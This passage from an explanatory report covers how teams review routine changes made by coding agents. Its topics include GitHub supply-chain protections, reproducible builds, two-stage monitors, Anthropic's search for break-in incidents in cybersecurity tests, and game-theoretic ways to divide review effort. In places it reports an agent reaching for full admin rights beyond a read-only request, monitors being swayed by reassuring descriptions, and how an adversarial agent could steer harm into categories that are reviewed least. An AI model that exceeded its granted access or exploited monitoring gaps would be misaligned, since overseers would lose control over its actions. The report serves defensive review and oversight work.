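| Rules on who and what starts workflows | Preview in June, full release by September | No | Anyone with write access can start runs until a team sets a rule |
| Three-day wait in Dependabot | July | Yes | Slow attacks and updates made by hand |
| Hold on suspicious workflow runs | July | Yes | Private repositories |
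| Workflow lockfiles | October | No | Harmful code that someone locks in |
| Block on a risky pull-request trigger | Set for December 2 | Yes | Private and internal repositories |
| Staged publishing on npm | May | No | An attacker who controls the maintainer's login |
| Network firewall for workflows | Technical preview | No | It records traffic but does not block it |

The `pull_request_target` trigger in the table lets a workflow that responds to an outsider's pull request use the project's own secrets. It is meant for harmless jobs such as labelling pull requests, but a workflow that also runs the outsider's code can expose all of those secrets. GitHub postponed its default block on the trigger by a month and lets projects that need the trigger allow it explicitly (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026).

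GitHub acknowledges that no single protection can stop supply-chain attacks, because each attack combines several weaknesses. If a harmful workflow sends secrets to an unfamiliar address, the firewall preview will leave a record that helps investigators, but it won't stop the secrets from being sent. GitHub plans to add blocking. It has not disclosed how it identifies the suspicious runs it holds, as TechRepublic points out, so a maintainer can't tell what the hold is likely to miss.

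Neither the hold nor the trigger block covers private repositories, where companies also use coding agents. A company has to set its own execution rules there. Before enforcing a rule, it can use a GitHub mode that lists the runs the rule would have stopped.

### Build scripts: compare what they produce

A build is reproducible if two people who start from the same source and use the same tools get byte-for-byte identical files. This takes some work, because builds often record the time or the name of a folder. Once its builds are reproducible, a project can check many build changes without anyone having to understand the build script.

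For a tidying edit that should have no effect, the reviewer builds the program before and after the edit and compares the resulting files. If they are identical, the edit changed nothing under those conditions. If the edit is supposed to change something, the comparison shows which parts of the program differ, and the author has to account for them. Comparing the lists of features switched on in each build also helps, and would have exposed the sabotaged security feature in xz.

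The same method applies to small text fixes. A corrected sentence in the manual should leave the built program untouched.

For a release, a second person or an independent service recreates the archive from the repository and compares it with the maintainer's. If packaging tools generate some of the files, both sides need the same versions of those tools, or the archives will differ even when nobody has tampered with them. This comparison would have exposed the altered helper in the xz archives. It would miss harmful code already in the repository, because both archives would include it. But unlike Malka's comparison of finished programs, it doesn't depend on building the software under the conditions the attacker targeted.

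### Test data: keep the recipe

A coding agent can easily follow Lins and colleagues' advice to store the commands that create a test file. The CI service can then recreate the file and compare it with the stored copy. A file that nobody can recreate needs a different explanation, such as the bug report it came from and the test that uses it.

Some legitimate test files will have no recipe, like the ones xz developers had made by hand. For these, a project can delete the test folder before it builds a release. This should not change the finished program, because test data should play no part in it. The malicious script in xz unpacked its code from test files, so it would have had nothing to unpack in such a build. The check suits projects with hundreds of test files because nobody has to judge each one.

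### Migrations: compare the settings that take effect

When a migration moves a configuration to a new file format, the diff is seldom useful. A reviewer needs to compare what the old and new configurations do, including the defaults that neither file mentions.

Suppose an agent moves the small web application's build from one CI service to another. The reviewer lists the settings in force under the old service: which events start a run, which secrets each job receives, what the job may change, which outside code it uses, and any time limits or required approvals. The reviewer then makes the same list for the new service and asks for a reason for every difference. If the old service withheld the publishing key from test runs by default and the new one does not, the lists will show the difference, but the diff will not, because neither file has a line for that setting.

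A reviewer can also compare the two configurations by running both on the same commit with publishing switched off. Both should run the same tests and build the same program. This won't run steps that happen only at a release, so someone has to read those or try them with a test version that no user will receive.

When a conversion tool exists, the agent should split the work into two pull requests. The first contains only the tool's output, which the reviewer confirms by running the tool again. The second contains the edits the agent made by hand, which are usually few enough to read. Splitting the work takes an agent little extra work, but the first pull request may not work on its own, so the team may have to merge both at the same time.

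These comparisons cover only settings that someone thinks to list. A migration may also depend on permissions set outside the repository, in a cloud account or on the CI service's website. The reviewer has to include those in both lists. The reviewer should also check that the migration has removed the old service's access, because otherwise the project keeps a second set of working credentials that nobody is watching.

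## How should monitors divide their attention among routine changes?

Few teams have time to run every check on every change. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites GitHub figures showing that monthly commits on the site rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion between April and August 2026. A monitor (a person or automated system that inspects changes for harm) has to choose which changes to examine closely. Harmful changes are so rare that even a good monitor will flag mostly harmless ones.

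### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company makes 10,000 routine changes in a year and 2 of them are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of harmful changes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, it will flag 1.8 harmful changes and about 100 harmless ones. That makes about 102 alerts, so someone who opens one has about a 1 in 57 chance of finding harm. The rate of 2 in 10,000 is invented, because nobody knows the true rate.

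A better catch rate would hardly help the person reading the alerts. If the monitor caught every harmful change, there would still be about 102 alerts, 2 of them real. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the total to about 12 alerts.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure for the same reason. A monitor that approved everything would be right 99.98% of the time. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* (Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues) therefore judges Datadog's monitor by its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of malicious changes it catches and the share of harmless changes it passes. Approving everything scores 50% on that measure.

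Too many false alerts can also lead people to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found in its August review that staff had sometimes dismissed its monitors' flags on flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Those flags didn't concern code changes, but a reviewer who has opened 50 false alerts in a row is likely to make the same mistake.

### What a second stage adds and what it costs

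Many monitors work in two stages. A quick first check covers every change, and a slower, more careful one examines only what the first has flagged. In the example, suppose the second stage keeps 90% of the real alerts and dismisses 95% of the false ones. People then receive between 6 and 7 alerts instead of 102. But the monitor as a whole catches 81% of harmful changes instead of 90%, because the second stage dismisses some real alerts and can't recover anything the first stage missed.

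Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the trade-off between blocking harmless actions and missing dangerous ones in a real product. In auto mode, a two-stage monitor approves or blocks the coding agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. These are Anthropic's own figures for individual actions, such as running a command, and the 17% is based on only 52 real cases.

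Datadog's results look better. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues report in *From single pull requests to full software packages* that a second stage reduced false alarms from 17 to 0 on 690 test diffs and raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86%. The one remaining error must be a malicious change that the monitor missed. A true false-alarm rate of about 0.4%, or 40 in 10,000 changes, could also produce zero false alarms in a sample of this size.

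Datadog's second stage can look up a contributor's history, earlier commits and records of known bad packages, while the first stage receives little more than the diff. This made the first stage weak at recognising web addresses that imitated Datadog's own, so the engineers added a fixed list for it to check against. They also had to make it flag changes more readily, because changes it clears are not examined again.

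The financial cost is small. Doutre and colleagues estimate that checking a median-sized software package costs 2.5 cents, assuming 5% of packages reach the second stage. The lost detections and the delay to harmless changes that wait for the second stage are more serious drawbacks.

### A search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for past incidents shows how much depends on the first stage. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins, involving six runs, which it disclosed that month. It had used an AI agent to find the runs that might have had internet access, and the agent missed some. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, the outside evaluator. Among them was the fourth incident, which no reviewer had seen because the search had missed it.

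Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and escalated 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The four incidents involved seven runs, about one for every 69 million transcripts. A person spending one minute on each escalated transcript would need more than 75 years of full-time work, so only an automated second stage was practical. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.03%, that stage would have sent about 2,800 harmless transcripts to people.

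Finding the known incidents again was a useful but small test of both stages. It doesn't show how many of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage cleared are harmful. Estimating that number requires reviewing a random sample of the cleared transcripts.

### How accurate are automated reviewers?

The published error rates come from very different tests, so they can't rank the products.

| Reviewer | Harmful cases caught | False alarms | Who measured it |
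|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | 24 of 31 pull requests (77%) | 0 of 6 | Chen and colleagues, who built a rival tool |
| PRGuard, running DeepSeek | 49 of 63 pull requests (78%) | 4 of 50 (8%) | Its developers, Chen and colleagues |
| PRGuard, running GPT-5.5 | 43 of 63 pull requests (68%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | Its developers, Chen and colleagues |
| Datadog's monitor, pull requests | At least 87%, calculated from its balanced accuracy | 0.03% | The vendor, Lamb and colleagues |
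| Datadog's monitor, packages | 95.5% | Described only as low | The vendor, Doutre and colleagues |
| Claude Code auto mode, single actions | 83% | 0.4% | The vendor, Anthropic |

Chen and colleagues built most of their test cases from real security fixes, by leaving out part of a fix or removing a protection. The flaws are therefore real, but nobody necessarily introduced them on purpose. The harmless pull requests contained the complete fixes, which also touch sensitive code, so routine changes would probably have lower false alarm rates than the 8% and 10% in the table. At 8%, 10,000 routine changes would produce 800 false alarms.

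A monitor can block a harmful change without identifying the flaw that makes it harmful. On the 31 pull requests that both tools reviewed, CodeRabbit blocked 24 but identified the actual flaw in only 16. PRGuard, running DeepSeek, blocked 22 and identified the flaw in 22, though the comparison may favour it because PRGuard had discovered 12 of the 31 flaws while running a different model. In one case, a reviewer blocked a change over an unrelated problem and never mentioned that the change let one project read another's data. A developer could have fixed the reported problem, resubmitted the change and merged it with the real flaw still in place.

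Missing protections were especially hard to identify. In 14 of the 31 cases, the flaw was a missing protection, such as a check on who owns a record. Both tools blocked nine of these, but CodeRabbit named what was missing in only three. It also failed to name the flaw in all seven cases where the evidence was outside the changed files. A configuration migration that drops a restriction could pose both difficulties, so an automated reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a migration is safe.

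Early prototypes of Datadog's monitor had a false-alarm rate above 10%. The company handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, so that rate would have meant about 1,000 false alerts a week, compared with 3 at the current 0.03%. The improvement took six months, partly because the team had to teach the monitor to ignore patterns they considered safe, which means it no longer checks for those patterns. The test set of a few hundred pull requests is too small to measure a rate of 0.03%, so that figure presumably comes from live use, where a missed attack may leave no record.

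Reassuring descriptions of a change can sway automated reviewers, as Anthropic found with one of its own monitors. A reviewer should therefore judge the change separately from its author's description.

### What should trigger a closer look?

A team can select a change for closer review because of the kind of chore it is, the access it gains, or a mismatch between the diff and the assigned task. For example, suppose an agent is assigned to update a date library from 4.1 to 4.2, and the update adds a new time-zone package. A rule based on category would pass the change because it is a routine minor update, and a rule based on mismatch would pass it because the diff matches the task exactly. A rule based on access would flag it because of the new package.

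The best argument for choosing which changes to review by category is that the rules are predictable and take little effort to apply. If every workflow edit needs a second person's approval, developers know this in advance, and an auditor can easily check that the team followed the rule. Categories can also save work when an ordinary program makes the change. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that make the same mechanical edit in many places. Meta's staff approve such a program once, and its individual edits then skip AI review. When a language model generates the edits, each one gets its own check because the output varies.

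Companies disagree about which categories of change are safe. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* lists tests as low risk, along with styling, documentation and refactoring. Meta also treats added tests as a sign of safety, but it doesn't let AI jobs with "test" in their names merge changes automatically, because it wants people to oversee changes to its testing systems. Meta's caution seems justified, since the xz attacker hid a backdoor in test files.

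**Access.** This trigger tracks the damage a change could do. Software can often detect a new package, a secret that a job did not have before or a broader permission without judging anyone's intentions. A one-line workflow edit and a thousand-line migration would both get a closer look if they gave the publishing key to a new job. OpenAI's Codex applies the same idea to single actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies any action that would cross the boundary of Codex's isolated workspace.

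A monitor that looks only for changes that gain new access can miss a harmful update to a trusted package, because the old version already had that access. The boundary between what is checked and what is not can also be in the wrong place. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, on the grounds that people can review those edits later. That is reasonable for most code, but it also exempts workflow files stored in the project. If the team also merges the pull request automatically, an edit to a workflow file may go unchecked both when the agent makes it and when it is merged.

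Comparing the diff with the assigned task can reveal problems that no list of categories anticipates. It also takes into account what the developer asked for, which an outside reviewer often doesn't know. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control when the request was for read-only access to billing data. Another task might have needed that role, so only the comparison with the request showed that it was wrong.

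The comparison works badly when the request is vague. In most of the missed actions that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR" had not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. The comparison will also raise many false alarms, since Watanabe and colleagues found that about 40% of agents' pull requests served several purposes. It would also have missed an update to the malicious axios release, because the update would have matched its task.

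Access should probably be the main trigger, because it depends least on how anyone describes the change. The mismatch trigger is worth adding where developers write specific assignments. Categories are most useful for setting a minimum level of review.

### If harm moves to whatever is watched least

Another problem with fixed categories is that someone who wants to hide a harmful change can learn which kinds of change skip review and use one of those. No public case shows a coding agent doing this, but the rules are often written in the repository, where an agent can read them.

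Anthropic's incidents are the closest real example. By summer Anthropic was monitoring its internal coding agents, but it acknowledges that this monitoring did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It generally checked only a sample of transcripts from these afterward. The models don't seem to have sought out this gap, since a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The case shows that harm can go unnoticed where monitoring is thinnest, but not that models deliberately choose to cause harm there.

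Monitors can compare the gaps by estimating the expected loss from a harmful change in each category. For one category, let L be the harm a harmful change would do if it got through, r the share of changes the team reviews, and d the chance that a review catches a harmful one. Review stops a harmful change with probability rd, so the expected loss from it is L(1 − rd).

Inspection theory, a branch of game theory, studies how to check people who may be trying to avoid detection. It assumes that an adversary knows the review rates and picks the category with the largest expected loss. The inspector should therefore try to lower the largest expected loss, even if this means reviewing fewer changes in a category that looks more dangerous.

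Suppose a team has 100 workflow edits and 100 build-script edits a month, and time to review 100 changes in total. A harmful workflow edit would cost $100,000 and a harmful build-script edit $50,000. A review catches either kind 80% of the time.

| Plan | Workflow edits reviewed | Build-script edits reviewed | Expected loss, harmful workflow edit | Expected loss, harmful build-script edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
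| Workflows only | 100% | 0% | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Even split | 50% | 50% | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Balanced losses | 75% | 25% | $40,000 | $40,000 |

With the 75–25 split between workflows and build scripts, the expected loss from a workflow edit is $100,000 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.8), or $40,000. The expected loss from a build script edit is $50,000 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.8), which is also $40,000, so an adversary gains nothing by switching. If monitors reviewed only workflows because those can do twice the damage, an adversary would switch to build scripts and cause an expected loss of $50,000.

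Honest mistakes don't move to whichever category is reviewed less. If a mistake is equally likely in both categories, the average loss is $35,000 when the team reviews only workflows and $40,000 under the balanced plan. Balancing the losses therefore protects against an adversary, but the team catches fewer costly accidents. Because most documented harm involving coding agents in ordinary use has been unintentional, a team could reasonably stay closer to the workflow-only plan, as long as it still reviews some build scripts.

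The formula also shows when more review is the wrong remedy. If the team removed the publishing key from its workflows, L there would fall to $50,000, and splitting the 100 reviews evenly would bring both losses down to $30,000. No split of those reviews could do that while the workflows held the key.

Nobody knows L or d precisely. If reviews caught only 40% of harmful build-script edits, the balanced plan would shift to 70% and 30%, and both losses would be $44,000. The best split changes little in this example, so a rough estimate may be enough to choose a split.

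### What random audits can and cannot find

A random audit covers some changes that no trigger has selected, including those that would otherwise merge automatically. The selection should happen after the author submits the change, so that no person or agent can know in advance which changes will be reviewed.

Small random audits are unlikely to find a rare harmful change. If 2 of a team's 10,000 changes are harmful, an audit of 1% has about a 2% chance of including either one. The team would have to review roughly 7,800 changes for a 95% chance of including at least one. Audits are more effective against repeated attempts. If a person or agent makes 50 harmful edits, a 1% audit has about a 39% chance of selecting at least one, and a single discovery would give the team reason to examine the rest.

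Audits also reveal more common faults in the triggers. If 2% of automatically merged updates contain a package that nobody noticed, an audit of 100 such updates will find about two of them, and the team can correct the rule that let them through. The same audits show whether the automated classifier has been miscategorizing workflow edits.

A team can estimate d by planting test changes instead of waiting for an attack. Datadog's security testers, for example, try to get changes past its monitor. The planted changes must be harmless, and someone has to make sure they never reach users.

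### Should low-risk changes merge without a person?

Organisations that let AI approve low-risk changes have good reasons. Vercel, a web-hosting company, found that pull requests in its largest repository took an average of 29 hours to merge once they were ready for review. People had approved over half of them without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. At Meta, the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that agents drive over 93% of the company's pull requests and that over 19% merge with no human reviewer. Intercom argues that small, frequent changes are safer because problems are easier to find and reverse. That is true of most bugs, but if a change has leaked a secret, reversing it doesn't make the secret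 safe again.

Asking people to approve everything also wears them out. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using a coding agent, Anthropic replaced an ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. But the pattern is similar in ordinary use. People approve 97% of requests to run a command or edit a file but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions.

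After Vercel let an AI model approve low-risk changes, 58% of pull requests merged without a human reviewer and the average wait fell to 10.9 hours. Each reviewer's load dropped from 13 pull requests a week to about 5. The wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. These are the company's own before-and-after figures, and something else may have contributed, but they still support the idea that reviewers do better work when they have fewer pull requests to review.

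The evidence that auto-approval is safe is weaker. Vercel reports that 671 low-risk changes skipped review and that it had to reverse none of them, which is good evidence about ordinary bugs but almost none about concealed harm. If 2 in 10,000 changes were harmful, there would be an 87% chance that 671 changes included no harmful ones, even with no checks. A team also reverses a change only when it notices a problem, and the event-stream code went unnoticed for more than two months.

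Meta's figures have the same limitation. Its system has merged more than 331,000 changes, which were later reversed a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. The system accepts only changes that already look safe, so lower rates are to be expected. Its risk score predicts mainly production incidents. In Adams and colleagues' example, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A deliberately harmful change that looks like a safe one could get a low score.

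Meta also requires each type of AI job to have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days and to stay within a daily limit, and it permanently blocks some jobs that have caused trouble. The daily limit helps whatever the cause of a problem, because it caps the number of bad changes. A clean record is good evidence against recurring mistakes, but a deliberate attacker can keep one too, as Jia Tan did for far longer than 60 days.

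Human approval doesn't guarantee that a change is safe either. The only change that caused an incident during Vercel's trial was an edit that a person approved after the AI had labelled it high risk. Pansuriya and colleagues advise using their predictions of whether maintainers will accept a change only to help people set priorities. This is sensible because a change that maintainers are likely to accept isn't necessarily safe.

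Auto-approval is easiest to justify where L is small. If a wrong sentence in a user manual could cost at most $500, the expected loss from leaving every such edit unreviewed would be far smaller than under any plan in the table. L is not small for new packages, workflow edits, build scripts and agent instruction files, even when the diff is, so these changes should wait for a person to review them.

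The rules that decide which changes count as low risk must be protected too, because one edit to them can remove review from a whole category of changes. According to Benjamin Stark, the software company Ona requires approval from its head of product design and engineering to change these rules or the AI reviewer's instructions. Ona also treats replacing the AI model as a material change to the policy, because a different model may approve different changes under the same rules.
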